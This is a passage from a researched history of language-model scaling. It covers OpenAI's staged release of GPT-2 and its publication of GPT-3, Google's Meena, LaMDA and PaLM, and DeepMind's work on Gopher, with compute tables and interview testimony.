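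A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said that withholding the model was also "a symbolic thing", meant to get the field used to caution before models became dangerous. Competition was another reason. In January 2019 Google researchers had described a related design, Transformer-XL, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting uses. Cameron recalled concluding that others were about to start talking about such systems and that OpenAI should "try and frame this". OpenAI therefore wanted attention from the start, though mainly for the risks. The episode suggests that OpenAI did not think it was far ahead of Google in generating text.

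Other groups soon had models of similar size, and some of them published before OpenAI did.

| Date in 2019 | Who | What outsiders could download |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI | GPT-2 with 117 million parameters |
| Late May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Smaller versions of Grover, a model for writing fake news, and the code to train it |
| By late August | OpenAI | GPT-2's second-largest version |
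| 22 August | Two Brown University students | A copy of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters |
| September | Salesforce | CTRL, with 1.6 billion parameters |
| September | The Grover team | The largest Grover |
| 5 November | OpenAI | GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters |

The Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, were computer science graduate students. Through a university contact, they got free time on Google's chips that would have cost about $500,000 at list prices. They trained ten models with slightly different data and settings, and the first was the best. It predicted text a little worse than the largest GPT-2 and better than the second largest. Most of the computing time was wasted, and Gokaslan thought someone willing to wait over a month could do the job for less than $10,000. They called their post "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too" and presented the copy as proof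 that staged release would not stop an attacker.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, it also published a review of what it had learned. The review was cautiously optimistic because the flood of machine-written disinformation that OpenAI had feared had not appeared on public platforms. That absence is fairly weak evidence that the model was harmless, since OpenAI could only search the internet for traces of the model's use. Cameron admitted that the number of similar models had contributed to the decision to release. Shevlane estimates that the staged release kept a model like the full GPT-2 away from malicious users for four to seven months.

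### What the secrecy advertised

Withholding GPT-2 made some people more interested in it. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had copied the largest version and would release it unless somebody changed his mind. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had made GPT-2 "a myth", and that putting something off limits made it more enticing. He had never used a Transformer before and spent about 200 hours on the project. His copy was much weaker than he had thought. He decided to keep it private after speaking to Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team, and to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that worries about superintelligent AI. By then his post had spread far beyond AI researchers, and one objection came from a Spanish website about pregnancy.

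The secrecy also led people to learn how to train such models. If OpenAI had released GPT-2 in February, Leahy and the Brown students could have downloaded it. Instead they worked out how to build a model with over a billion parameters, using chips from a Google programme that lends them to researchers. The papers on Grover and CTRL acknowledge similar help from Google. According to Gokaslan, Google had a commercial reason to help. For a while its chips were by far the easiest way to train models of this size, so GPT-2 was "really good marketing" for them. Nvidia then published its own training code for much the same reason.

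But the public argument was mostly about danger. OpenAI had briefed a few journalists before the announcement, and researchers complained that it was feeding the press a scary story about a model much like everyone else's. Some suspected that OpenAI was trying to attract investors, and it did announce its capped-profit company the following month. One critic wrote that the work was well within mainstream language research. That objection could have supported scaling, because if the method was ordinary, the model's size was the obvious explanation for its results. Many researchers seem to have concluded instead that OpenAI was exaggerating. Leahy, by then a critic of OpenAI's influence, recalled that people still widely considered scaling "a very silly thing to do" until GPT-3.

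An open release might have publicized scaling just as well. Google had released BERT openly in 2018, and Microsoft cited it alongside GPT-2 when announcing Turing-NLG. Other companies also adopted OpenAI's caution, so outsiders had fewer large models to try. Hugging Face, an AI company otherwise committed to open source, held back its larger copies of GPT-2 until OpenAI released its own. AI21, an Israeli company, did the same although it thought the danger was overstated. Microsoft did not release Turing-NLG either, which Cameron attributed to worries about misuse.

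The secrecy probably made GPT-2 more famous and gave a few outsiders a reason to learn large-scale training, but it probably did little to convince people in the field that a far larger model would be worth the money.

### A dull paper about GPT-3

With GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers tried to avoid attention. Cameron told Shevlane that the model "existed for a long time before the paper came out" and that OpenAI had delayed the paper, partly out of concern about speeding up progress towards general intelligence. The delay lasted only months, and Cameron doubted that it mattered much. It was also uncomfortable, because another laboratory might have published first. OpenAI's staff could not see their rivals' plans, and they evidently did not think a similar model was years away. In hindsight their fear looks exaggerated, since no rival published a comparable model that year.

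Cottier guesses that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before it published the GPT-3 paper, and that it could have published about four months sooner. He has low confidence in this guess, which depends partly on his intuition about how long it takes to test a model and write a paper. Cameron recalls that researchers began building an internal service for OpenAI's larger models in early January 2020, which fits the guess but doesn't confirm it. If Cottier is right, OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 when it published the scaling-laws paper that January, so it already had the confirmation of the paper's forecast that outsiders saw four months later.

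OpenAI delayed its work on scaling laws too, according to Shevlane. Another employee, under the name Robin, said that staff had considered whether such papers would encourage companies and governments to buy more compute and race each other, as well as the benefits of making the field more scientific. Robin found such arguments hard to settle in the abstract, and mentioned that researchers have a career interest in publishing. OpenAI therefore published the two papers despite having foreseen the effect that people later attributed to them.

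The plan for GPT-3, as Cameron described it, was to release "just a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis from several disciplines. The paper discussed the model's weaknesses at length and gave little prominence to examples of its writing, which would have been the easiest way for readers to see what it could do. OpenAI published no blog post about the paper, and the authors announced it on Twitter. Some of the early scoffing at GPT-3 may have been a result of this presentation, so it is an unreliable guide to how impressed researchers would have been had they been able to use the model.

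### Two weeks in July

Despite its caution, OpenAI announced its first commercial product in June 2020, an application programming interface (API). Customers' software would send text to GPT-3 on OpenAI's servers and get the model's continuation back, so customers could use the model without having a copy. OpenAI could also watch what people did with it and cut off anyone who broke the rules. OpenAI had first built the API for its own staff, because the more of them tried the large models, the more they discovered. Some then saw that GPT-3 might be good enough to sell. Cameron added that the agreement with Microsoft gave OpenAI some incentive to show that it could make money.

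Even the product announcement attracted little public interest. On Cottier's reading of Google's search data, searches for "GPT-3" stayed at 1 to 2% of their eventual peak from the paper's release until 11 July. They then rose steeply and peaked in the week of 19 to 25 July, about eight weeks after the paper came out.

Activity on Twitter followed the same pattern. Shevlane downloaded about 63,000 tweets that mentioned GPT-3 between 12 and 22 July. The rate rose from almost none at the start of that period to about 900 every three hours around 20 July, or roughly 3,000 with retweets. The most popular tweets came from early users who showed GPT-3 writing working code. A demonstration of a few lines of English turning into a program is much easier to appreciate than a table of test scores, and people can share it with anyone. ChatGPT had a similar effect on a far larger scale in 2022.

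Google reports searches relative to the peak, so its figures show when interest rose but not how many people were interested. Shevlane does not rely heavily on the tweet counts, because Twitter may not have supplied every matching tweet. Still, these two independent measures rose in the same fortnight, and the model had not changed since May. The only obvious change was that outsiders were using it and posting the results. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* also says that samples from the API impressed people in the months before the paper won its prize.

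The new audience also argued about whether GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence. Zimmermann, introducing a collection of responses in *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, noted that some people hoped or feared it was. Others, including OpenAI's chief executive, called such claims vastly overstated. The demonstrations therefore brought the strong form of the scaling hypothesis to people who would not have read a paper about loss curves, even though the company selling the model played down such claims.

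### Which audience mattered

The July demonstrations account for most of the public attention to GPT-3 in 2020, but the public could not build a rival model. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy later helped to lead, tried to copy GPT-3 but struggled to get enough chips. Its largest model in February 2022 had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. The organisations that could afford a full-size copy mostly employed researchers who would have read the paper in May even without the demonstrations. Leahy thought almost all of what he saw as the damage was done "the moment the paper was published". He compared it to the atomic bomb, whose only real secret was that it was possible.

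Leahy was already following OpenAI closely, so he may underestimate how much other people needed to be shown. A researcher at Google might have learned little from a video of GPT-3 writing code, but an executive who had to approve millions of dollars of computing time may have learned much more, being less likely to have read the long and deliberately dull paper. The API also gave businesses something to copy. AI21 and Cohere, a Canadian company, both trained models like GPT-3 and sold access in the same way. AI21's terms of use even mistakenly linked to OpenAI's charter in places where they named AI21. Cottier estimates GPT-3's effect on Google and DeepMind at around six months, but could not tell whether inside knowledge, the paper or the later excitement had caused it.

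The originators' research and OpenAI's publicity involved some of the same people. Clark, whose team took a leading part in GPT-2's staged release, was also an author of the GPT-3 paper and later a founder of Anthropic. Research and publicity are somewhat easier to separate for GPT-3. Shevlane describes the people who built the model as wanting to limit the attention it got, whereas a product needed customers who had heard of it. When several researchers left at the end of 2020, many onlookers guessed that they objected to the company's commercial direction, usually citing the API, but the researchers had not said so publicly.

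OpenAI's decision to sell access probably mattered more to the general public than anything the originators wrote. The research probably mattered more to the few laboratories able to respond, with the demonstrations helping to persuade managers. The product also depended on the research. OpenAI's staff had earlier used GPT-2 as a chatbot in their office messaging system, but they did not think they had something to sell until GPT-3. Without the originators, OpenAI would have had the same commercial motive but might not have had a product good enough to show.

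## Google's investment in scale, from the Transformer to PaLM

Google also built a chatbot, Meena, that it did not release. It described Meena in a paper in January 2020, four months before GPT-3 came out. Training Meena took more than a third as much compute as training GPT-3, but Meena had only 2.6 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and Google built it only for conversation. Google and OpenAI were thus willing to use fairly similar amounts of compute on a single training run, but they used it very differently.

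### The models in order

The best compute figures come from Google. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) counted the operations used to train several large language models so they could calculate the emissions. Most of the team worked at Google and knew how the company had trained its models. The table combines their figures with Brown and colleagues' figure for BERT and an estimate for PaLM.

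| Date | Model | Type | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Mixture-of-experts network | Sparse | Up to 137 billion | Not counted |
| June 2017 | Transformer, larger version | Dense | 0.21 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| October 2018 | BERT | Dense | 0.3 billion | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| October 2019 | T5 | Dense | 11 billion | 4.1 × 10²² |
| January 2020 | Meena | Dense | 2.6 billion | 1.1 × 10²³ |
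| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Dense | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| June 2020 | GShard | Sparse | 600 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| January 2021 | Switch Transformer | Sparse | 1.5 trillion | 8.2 × 10²² |
| May 2021 | LaMDA | Dense | 137 billion (published in 2022) | Not counted |
| December 2021 | GLaM | Sparse | 1.2 trillion | Not counted |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Dense | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The PaLM estimate uses the rule from the start of the report. According to *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of such systems, Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens:

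6 × (5.4 × 10¹¹) × (7.8 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

None of these figures is exact. Google's count for T5, for example, is about a quarter higher than the one Brown and colleagues gave.

Google's compute rose steeply up to Meena, which took about 7,000 times as much as the Transformer of two and a half years earlier and 2.8 times as much as T5. GPT-3 in turn took 2.8 times as much as Meena, so in compute it was the next step in a series that Google had begun. Google did not take that step in the following year. GShard and the Switch Transformer had enormous parameter counts but used less compute than Meena.

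### Why sparse parameter counts mislead

Shazeer was the lead author of the 2017 mixture-of-experts paper. Its largest network had almost as many parameters as GPT-3, which came more than three years later. Still, people don't generally regard it as an early GPT-3.

Some layers of such a network consist of many alternative blocks, called experts. For each token, a small additional network scores the experts and sends the token to only a few of them. Adding experts therefore increases the number of parameters and the memory needed to store them, but barely changes the amount of computation.

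The Switch Transformer used about 1.5 billion of its 1.5 trillion parameters, or 0.1%, on each token. It had almost nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 but took about a quarter of the training compute. GShard had 55 times as many parameters as T5 but took a third of the compute. Ranking models by parameters in early 2021 would have put Google far ahead of OpenAI, although Google's largest published training run by compute was still Meena.

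A parameter that works on one token in a thousand contributes much less than one that works on every token. Kaplan and colleagues had measured dense models, so their formula could not predict the Switch Transformer's loss from its 1.5 trillion parameters. Compute is a fairer basis for comparing sparse models with dense ones, though it somewhat underrates sparse models because they get more out of each operation. Patterson and colleagues cite training speeds up to seven times faster on the same hardware.

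That efficiency was the attraction for Google. Patterson's team, which included Jeff Dean, then the company's head of AI research, recommended large sparse models because they could use less than a tenth of the energy of dense ones without losing accuracy. The team also endorsed earlier calls by Strubell, Schwartz and others to judge models partly by their efficiency. Sparse models were a sensible way for Google to get better results without paying for more computation. OpenAI took almost the opposite approach, paying for far more computation because it expected the results to be worth it.

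### What Google did with a third of GPT-3's compute

Of these models, Meena fits least well with the story that Google fell behind. Its paper, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), came out in the same month as OpenAI's scaling laws paper and addressed much the same question about conversation. Most chatbots of the time combined several hand-designed components. Adiwardana's team wanted to know whether they could simply enlarge a single neural network instead.

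Google researchers trained Meena solely to predict the next token in 40 billion words of public social media conversations. They then asked crowd workers whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to what the other person had written. They checked for specificity because a program that only ever answers "I don't know" or "ok" makes sense 70% of the time. The final score was the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific.

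| Who was talking | Score |
|---|---|
| People | 86% |
| Meena, with filtering of its replies and other adjustments | 79% |
| Meena, network alone | 72% |
| Best earlier chatbots tested | 56% |

The team also compared versions of Meena that differed in perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text and equals e raised to the power of the loss. The best version had a perplexity of 10.2, about the same uncertainty as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. People rated the conversation higher when perplexity was lower, and the relationship was nearly linear (R² = 0.93). Adiwardana and colleagues concluded that human-level conversation might be within reach if they could lower perplexity further.

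Kaplan and colleagues had left open whether lower loss would make a model more useful. Google now had some evidence that it would for chatbots. A Google manager who read both papers in early 2020 could have combined OpenAI's findings on how to lower the loss with Google's experiment, which suggested that people would notice the difference.

But Meena was a very odd use of so much compute. By the usual rule, 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP is enough to train a model of Meena's size on about 7 trillion tokens. Since the training text had only 40 billion words, Google must have gone through it more than a hundred times. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on less than one full pass through most of its text. By the formula in the scaling-laws paper, the best model for Meena's compute would have had about 240 billion parameters, some ninety times as many as Meena. DeepMind's later correction would reduce this to tens of billions,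 still far more than Meena had.

Google may have had good reasons to keep the model small, since a chatbot has to answer quickly and every reply costs money. Patterson and colleagues pointed out that most companies spend more energy running a model for users than training it, and cited an Nvidia estimate that running models makes up 80 to 90% of machine learning work. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, a small model trained for a very long time can be cheaper, though building one is a poor way to find out what a much larger model can do.

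The training budget therefore can't explain why Google did not build GPT-3 first. At Branwen's price for GPT-3, Meena's training would have cost about $1.8 million, and somebody at Google had obtained the chips for it despite the internal market for computing time that Luan described. OpenAI's advantage was partly that Kaplan, McCandlish and their colleagues had worked out how to divide such a budget. The scaling-laws paper therefore matters more than it would if rivals had lacked only the willingness to spend.

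### Shazeer's supercomputer and the Meena memo

At least one person at Google had wanted a much larger model. In *Hot Chips Keynote*, Shazeer (2025) showed slides that he dated to 2018. They compare two Transformers that he had trained on Wikipedia without its article on Abraham Lincoln, and then asked to write that article. The model with 33 million parameters described Lincoln as "an American voodoo activist". The one with 5 billion wrote a fluent biography of a lawyer who became president in March 1861 and was assassinated in April 1865, though it got his birthplace wrong and called him the 19th president instead of the 16th. The larger model had more than three times as many parameters as GPT-2, which OpenAI had not yet announced.

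Shazeer then worked out what something larger would take, with the same rule that Kaplan and colleagues later published:

(10¹¹ parameters) × (10¹¹ tokens) × 6 / 1 week ≈ 10¹⁷ operations a second

The next slide reads "So build a supercomputer". Another slide lists a machine with a thousandth of that speed at $1.35 an hour. Renting a thousand of them for a week would have cost about $227,000. The real bill would have been higher, because chips lose time exchanging data and first attempts fail. Still, in a clear case of hardware overhang, Google could have trained a model with 100 billion parameters about two years before GPT-3, for a sum that was trivial by its standards.

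Shazeer followed these slides with one reading "I Told You So", so he had good reason to pick the ones that aged best. But their details fit the date. They cite OpenAI's first GPT as the template for pretraining on web text and then fine-tuning for many tasks, and they don't mention GPT-2. The citation also shows that Shazeer's plan owed something to OpenAI, though not to the originators of the scaling hypothesis.

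Meena led Shazeer to write an internal memo, "MEENA Eats The World". Dylan Patel and Nishball (2023) describe it in *Google Gemini Eats The World*, an article in the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. They write that Shazeer expected language models to enter people's lives in many ways and to take up most of the world's computing power, and that Google's decision-makers "mostly ignored or even laughed at" the memo. The *Wall Street Journal*, citing people who knew the memo's contents, reported that Shazeer predicted Meena could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars (relayed in International Business Times, *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*).

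According to both accounts, the memo existed and was very ambitious. The laughter is less certain, since only Patel and Nishball mention it and they don't name a witness. They also wrote after ChatGPT's release, when the story of an ignored prophet was attractive. Either way, a memo saying that a company's main business may become obsolete would probably get an awkward reception, even from managers who believed it.

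The executives' actions are better documented. *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Fox Business, traces Meena to a side project started by the engineer Daniel De Freitas while he worked on YouTube. The team wanted to give outsiders limited access, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project. Shazeer joined the project, and the team gave the model more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed two recorded conversations in which LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. De Freitas and Shazeer left later that year to start their own company.

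Accounts of Google's failure often confuse its refusal to release models with a refusal to enlarge them. Its executives kept Meena from the public but let the team build a bigger version. Shazeer recalled in an interview published by the investment firm a16z that the chatbot became an "internal viral sensation" once it ran on giant models, and that brand risk was the obstacle to launching it. Still, a company that won't release a chatbot has little reason to pay for an even larger one. OpenAI had no search business to protect, and its agreement with Microsoft gave it a reason to sell.

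### The case that Google was already on the way

Google's confidence in large networks goes back at least to 2012. In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* (Patel), a joint interview, Dean described a network his team had trained on 10 million images from YouTube videos, using 16,000 processor cores. One of its units came to respond to cats' faces, though nobody had told the network what a cat was. The network was about fifty times larger than any before it, and it improved the best result on a 20,000-category image-recognition test by 60%. Dean took this as evidence that his team should keep enlarging networks. He gave the investment firm Sequoia Capital much the same account, but said the network was sixty times larger than earlier ones.

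Google acted on this view for years. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, compared the largest training runs that companies had announced. They found that Google's AI laboratories led for much of the 2010s and that the laboratories' largest run grew about 10 million-fold in 11 years. They also found that the ten largest documented language models used Google's inventions about three times as often as OpenAI's. This record suggests that Google did not depend on OpenAI to learn that larger networks work better.

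Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on models such as BERT, told Cottier that GPT-3 was "impressive from an engineering point of view" but not surprising. Turc thought somebody else would inevitably have reached the same scale, and that Google had the resources to do it even before OpenAI did. If this was a common view at Google, GPT-3 can't have changed many minds there about whether a larger model was possible.

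LaMDA is the most relevant model for this reading because it grew out of Meena, which Google had built before GPT-3 came out. By 2020, De Freitas and Shazeer were already trying to get it into Google Assistant. Google might well have produced a model with over 100 billion dense parameters in 2021 without GPT-3. But Fox Business does not date the decision to give LaMDA more compute. If the team got its extra chips in March 2020, GPT-3 did not influence the decision. If the chips came in the autumn, GPT-3 may have been the best argument for them.

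### The case that Google was improving its products

The rest of Google's record looks less like a bet on scale. Its first very large language model was Och's table of word sequences for translation. Dean told Patel that when he first heard of the system, it took twelve hours to translate a sentence. Dean spent two or three months compressing the table to fit in the memory of 200 machines, which cut the time to about a tenth of a second. Google later used such models to complete what people were typing. Shazeer told Patel he had never thought such tables would become artificial intelligence. He changed his view only when he saw early neural language models, and came to think that a program that could predict text really well could do almost anything.

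GShard, which Google published a month after GPT-3, was also a translation system. Patterson and colleagues gave two reasons for studying language processing, one of which was its importance in Google's products. These products paid for large models but also limited their size, because once a translation model is good enough and cheap enough, there is no product reason to build one a hundred times larger to see what else it might do.

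Turc's evidence also supports this side. Turc was sure that Google could have matched GPT-3, but found it "unclear" whether doing so "would have been a priority" and would not guess a date. The question of priority seems more important, because Google's ability was never in much doubt. Luan went further in his interview with Latent Space. He said that if Google's research leaders had been used to concentrating resources, they would have offered Shazeer half of the company's AI chips, and "they would have destroyed us". OpenAI gave Amodei about half of its own, much smaller supply.

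Brin made the bluntest admission, in a Stanford talk in December 2025. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes him as saying that Google "didn't necessarily invest in scaling the compute" and was too scared to put chatbots in front of people because they "say dumb things". Founders don't often volunteer that their company missed such a valuable technology, which makes the remark more credible. But Fortune (2026) reports that Brin stepped back from daily work in late 2019, so he saw the years that matter most here from a distance. His account also suits a company that now spends heavily on AI, since it implies that its earlier error was to spend too little.

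Taken literally, "didn't invest in scaling" is too strong, given the size of Meena's training run, but it is true of the particular investment that OpenAI made. From 2018 on, Google had Shazeer's cost estimate, software to split a model across many chips, and a 5-billion-parameter model built with that software. It then published T5, with about twice as many parameters, and Meena, a chatbot with about half as many. During that time, nobody with authority over the chips seems to have wanted to know what a general model with 100 billion parameters would do.

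Shazeer's slides may partly explain this. They contain two sample biographies and a price, but no scaling curve. A manager could see that the larger model wrote better, but could not tell how much better the next one would be. OpenAI's managers, by contrast, had Kaplan's measurements. In the joint interview, Patel asked Shazeer how inevitable such ideas are, and he answered that they were in the air but that "you need some group to go do it". He was thinking mainly of attention, but the remark applies to GPT-3 at least as well.

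Dean and Shazeer were both leading Google's Gemini models when they spoke to Patel, and had some interest in presenting the company as a consistent believer in scale. Both have since left. Shazeer went to OpenAI in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), and Dean left for a startup in August, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

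### PaLM's debts

PaLM was the first Google language model to clearly surpass GPT-3, with three times the parameters and eight times the training compute. It appeared 23 months after GPT-3, which seems slow for a company that already had the chips and the expertise. Google also divided the training compute very differently than it had for T5 and Meena.

| Model | Training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
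| Meena | About 2,800 |
| T5 | 91 |
| GPT-3 | 1.7 |
| PaLM | 1.4 |

PaLM had 49 times as many parameters as T5 but trained on fewer tokens, as one would expect if Google were following OpenAI's example. But Google also had its own precedent for a huge model trained on relatively little text in Shazeer's 2018 calculation, which assumed one token per parameter. Shazeer also co-wrote the PaLM paper, though he had left Google by the time it came out.

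PaLM's design also has mixed origins. The model is a dense network that only predicts the next token, like the GPT models and unlike T5. This was not the obvious choice for Google, because PaLM is named after Pathways, a system for spreading one training run over thousands of chips, and when Dean presented Pathways in October 2021, he described a future of sparse models that could each handle many tasks. But the catalogue *Transformer models* also lists several changes PaLM made to the standard Transformer. Two of them, a different way of combining numbers inside each layer and a more efficient form of attention, come from papers Shazeer wrote at Google in 2019 and 2020.

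Some of Google's knowledge of scaling came from people who had worked on it elsewhere. PaLM's authors, whom Cottier and colleagues list in full, include Luan and Rewon Child, both formerly at OpenAI, and Sharan Narang, who worked on the Baidu study. Child had also co-authored the scaling-laws paper. Google therefore had several sources of knowledge to draw on for PaLM, not all of which depended on the originators.

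LaMDA probably depended less on GPT-3 than PaLM did. Google already had a team, a working chatbot and a reason to enlarge it before May 2020, so it would probably have built something like LaMDA anyway, perhaps with fewer parameters and more training passes over the same conversations. PaLM is harder to imagine without OpenAI's example, because Google had no product that needed a general-purpose model with 540 billion parameters, and its own researchers had spent the previous two years showing how to avoid the expense of training one.

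## DeepMind's turn to language models: Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind had none of Google's commercial reasons for caution, since it had no search engine to protect and no product that limited the size of its models. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded it in 2010 to build general intelligence, and Google, which bought it in 2014, supplied the chips. Yet this ambition and hardware evidently weren't enough to produce a GPT-3. When DeepMind presented Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, in December 2021, Kahn (2021) noted in *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension* that DeepMind had done far less work on language than OpenAI, Facebook, Microsoft, Alibaba, Baidu or Google itself.

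### A laboratory that preferred games

DeepMind made its name with early programs that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, with AlphaGo, which beat the world's top Go player, and with AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. According to *Book Review*, a blog post on the company's history, language models were never as central to DeepMind's strategy as to OpenAI's. The post also describes the AlphaFold team using a Transformer on proteins, so unfamiliarity with the design can't have been the obstacle to working on language models.

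UX Magazine's excerpt from *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, quotes DeepMind's founding business plan, which listed the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" among "mistaken yet highly influential hypotheses". Hassabis, who ran the laboratory until August 2026 according to the Chinese site Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), thought of language as a system of symbols that could not make a machine intelligent by itself.

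He gave Mallaby two reasons. One was grounding, the problem of connecting words to the things they stand for. A program might read all of Wikipedia and still not understand that a dropped glass will smash, or what it feels like to pick one up. Hassabis believed a machine had to learn such things by acting, either in a robot's body or in a simulated world such as a game. Bender and Koller make much the same point with their octopus thought experiment. Hassabis now thinks that language is more grounded than he assumed, and that models also get some grounding from the people who rate their answers.

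His other reason was the variety of human life. He would have guessed that describing everything people might do takes an astronomical amount of information, perhaps 10⁵⁰ bits, so that all the text in the world would cover almost none of it. He told Mallaby that he would have expected a model trained on the whole internet to be "pathetic". He now puts the internet at about fourteen trillion words and thinks that this covers most human behaviour.

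This second doubt matters more for the timing because it was a guess about quantities, which nobody could check by argument. Sceptics who expected text to run out of useful content had little reason to pay for the experiment that would have proved them wrong. OpenAI paid for that experiment when it trained GPT-3.

Hassabis was speaking after ChatGPT's release, and Mallaby relies heavily on his account. The book draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. *The Infinity Man*, an otherwise warm review, suggests that Mallaby may have grown a little too close to him. But people seldom invent their own misjudgements, and the business plan was written long before anyone had a reason to change the story. Mallaby also reports that Hassabis and his colleagues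 looked down on OpenAI's work as engineering, "all brute force and no intelligence".

Mallaby leans towards the view that technology sets the pace and people have little choice. In a passage quoted in *The Infinity Man*, he writes that both DeepMind's slow start and its later sprint to catch up with ChatGPT "illustrated the forces of technological determinism". Determinism explains the sprint better than the slow start. DeepMind and OpenAI had access to the Transformer in the same years, and DeepMind had the richer owner. If technology alone had determined the timing, they should have started at about the same time.

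### Gopher

DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours, a little over five weeks, in November and December 2020 at a Google data centre in Georgia. This gave it a dense model larger than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI published its paper. The training run began days or weeks after Branwen looked for imitators in late October 2020 and found nothing above 17 billion parameters.

DeepMind kept Gopher secret for a year, and Cottier estimates that it could have published nine months sooner. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who worked on Gopher, told him that DeepMind withheld the model, its code and its data to limit the spread of things "that can cause harm if not aligned further". Cottier guesses that the delay had the same motive. Publication dates therefore make GPT-3's rivals look slower than they were. In September 2021, professional forecasters predicted, on average, that the best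 score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, would be 57.1% in June 2022. Gopher, which had finished training nine months before they made this forecast, scores 60.0%.

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) tested Gopher on 152 tasks. Language model scores had already been published for 124 of them, and Gopher beat the best previous score on 100 of those. The gains were largest in reading comprehension and in knowledge-heavy subjects such as medicine and the humanities.

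The team also trained five smaller models, from 44 million to 7.1 billion parameters, on the same text for the same number of tokens, so any difference between them and Gopher must come from size and the extra compute that goes with it. Gopher beat the best smaller model by more than 25% on 79 tasks and by less than that on 57, and did not beat it on 16. Accuracy rose from 16.8% to 52.7% on a test of recognising figures of speech, but Gopher did worse than smaller models in abstract algebra and high-school mathematics.

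Rae and colleagues concluded that scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning, though they allowed that new abilities might still appear in larger models. Later systems have far surpassed Gopher at mathematics, through new training methods as well as size. In 2021, however, the result gave DeepMind a reason to keep its other research going. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gopher's developers, told Kahn that language and scale were "part of a broader portfolio of approaches", which is close to the weak version of the scaling hypothesis that Branwen had attributed to DeepMind. By then DeepMind had used nearly twice as much compute to train Gopher as OpenAI had used for GPT-3, but it had not accepted the belief that led OpenAI to build GPT-3.

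### Irving's testimony

If DeepMind had built Gopher without any push from OpenAI, that would be strong evidence that the originators were replaceable. The best source on this is Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 and became the last author on the Gopher paper. He told Cottier that colleagues had started to scale up language models "soon after I joined", so before GPT-3 was public, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

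The early start was meant to serve AI safety, for which Irving and others wanted to use language models. People may be unable to check the work of a system that knows much more than they do, so safety researchers had proposed splitting up the job. In one scheme, called debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges. In others, a model breaks a hard task into pieces that people can supervise. All of these schemes need models that can follow a human argument, and Rae and colleagues call safety "a central motivation" of their work. Safety thus gave DeepMind a reason to want larger language models whether or not it planned a product or believed that text leads to general intelligence.

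But this reason reached DeepMind partly through Irving, who had just left OpenAI. In 2019 he had written a paper on safety with Amanda Askell, who later co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. If Cottier's guess about dates is right, OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in the month Irving changed jobs. He may well have known that his former colleagues were building a very large model, though there is no sign that he passed on anything confidential.

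OpenAI's influence is also visible in the model. Rae's team started from the design of GPT-2 and changed how the network keeps its numbers in range and how it represents the order of the tokens. Like GPT-3, Gopher reads 2,048 tokens at a time and was trained on 300 billion. DeepMind's text collection, finished in November 2020, held about 2.35 trillion tokens, of which training used only 12.8%. A team working out the amount of data for itself would have been unlikely to choose the same figure as OpenAI.

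Gopher therefore can't count as multiple discovery. It shows that DeepMind could match GPT-3 within months once it decided to, and Irving's account suggests that it was already moving in that direction. How far it would have gone on its own is much less clear. A team that wanted models to debate with might have been content with ten billion parameters for a year or two, and it took an "organizational push" to turn that interest into a five-week training run on thousands of chips. Irving had no obvious motive to exaggerate a rival's influence on his own project, so his remark deserves some weight. But it is one sentence from one person, written about two years after the events.

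Irving was not one of the originators, but his move from OpenAI also shows why it is hard to separate them from the rest of the company. If they had never worked at OpenAI, he might still have brought an interest in large language models to DeepMind, but without GPT-3 he would have had much less evidence to cite when asking for chips.

### Three ways to find the best size

Because every model in the Gopher family trained on 300 billion tokens, DeepMind could measure how much size helped but could not tell whether a smaller model trained on more text would have done better. Jordan Hoffmann and 21 colleagues studied this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate how best to divide a compute budget between model size and training data.

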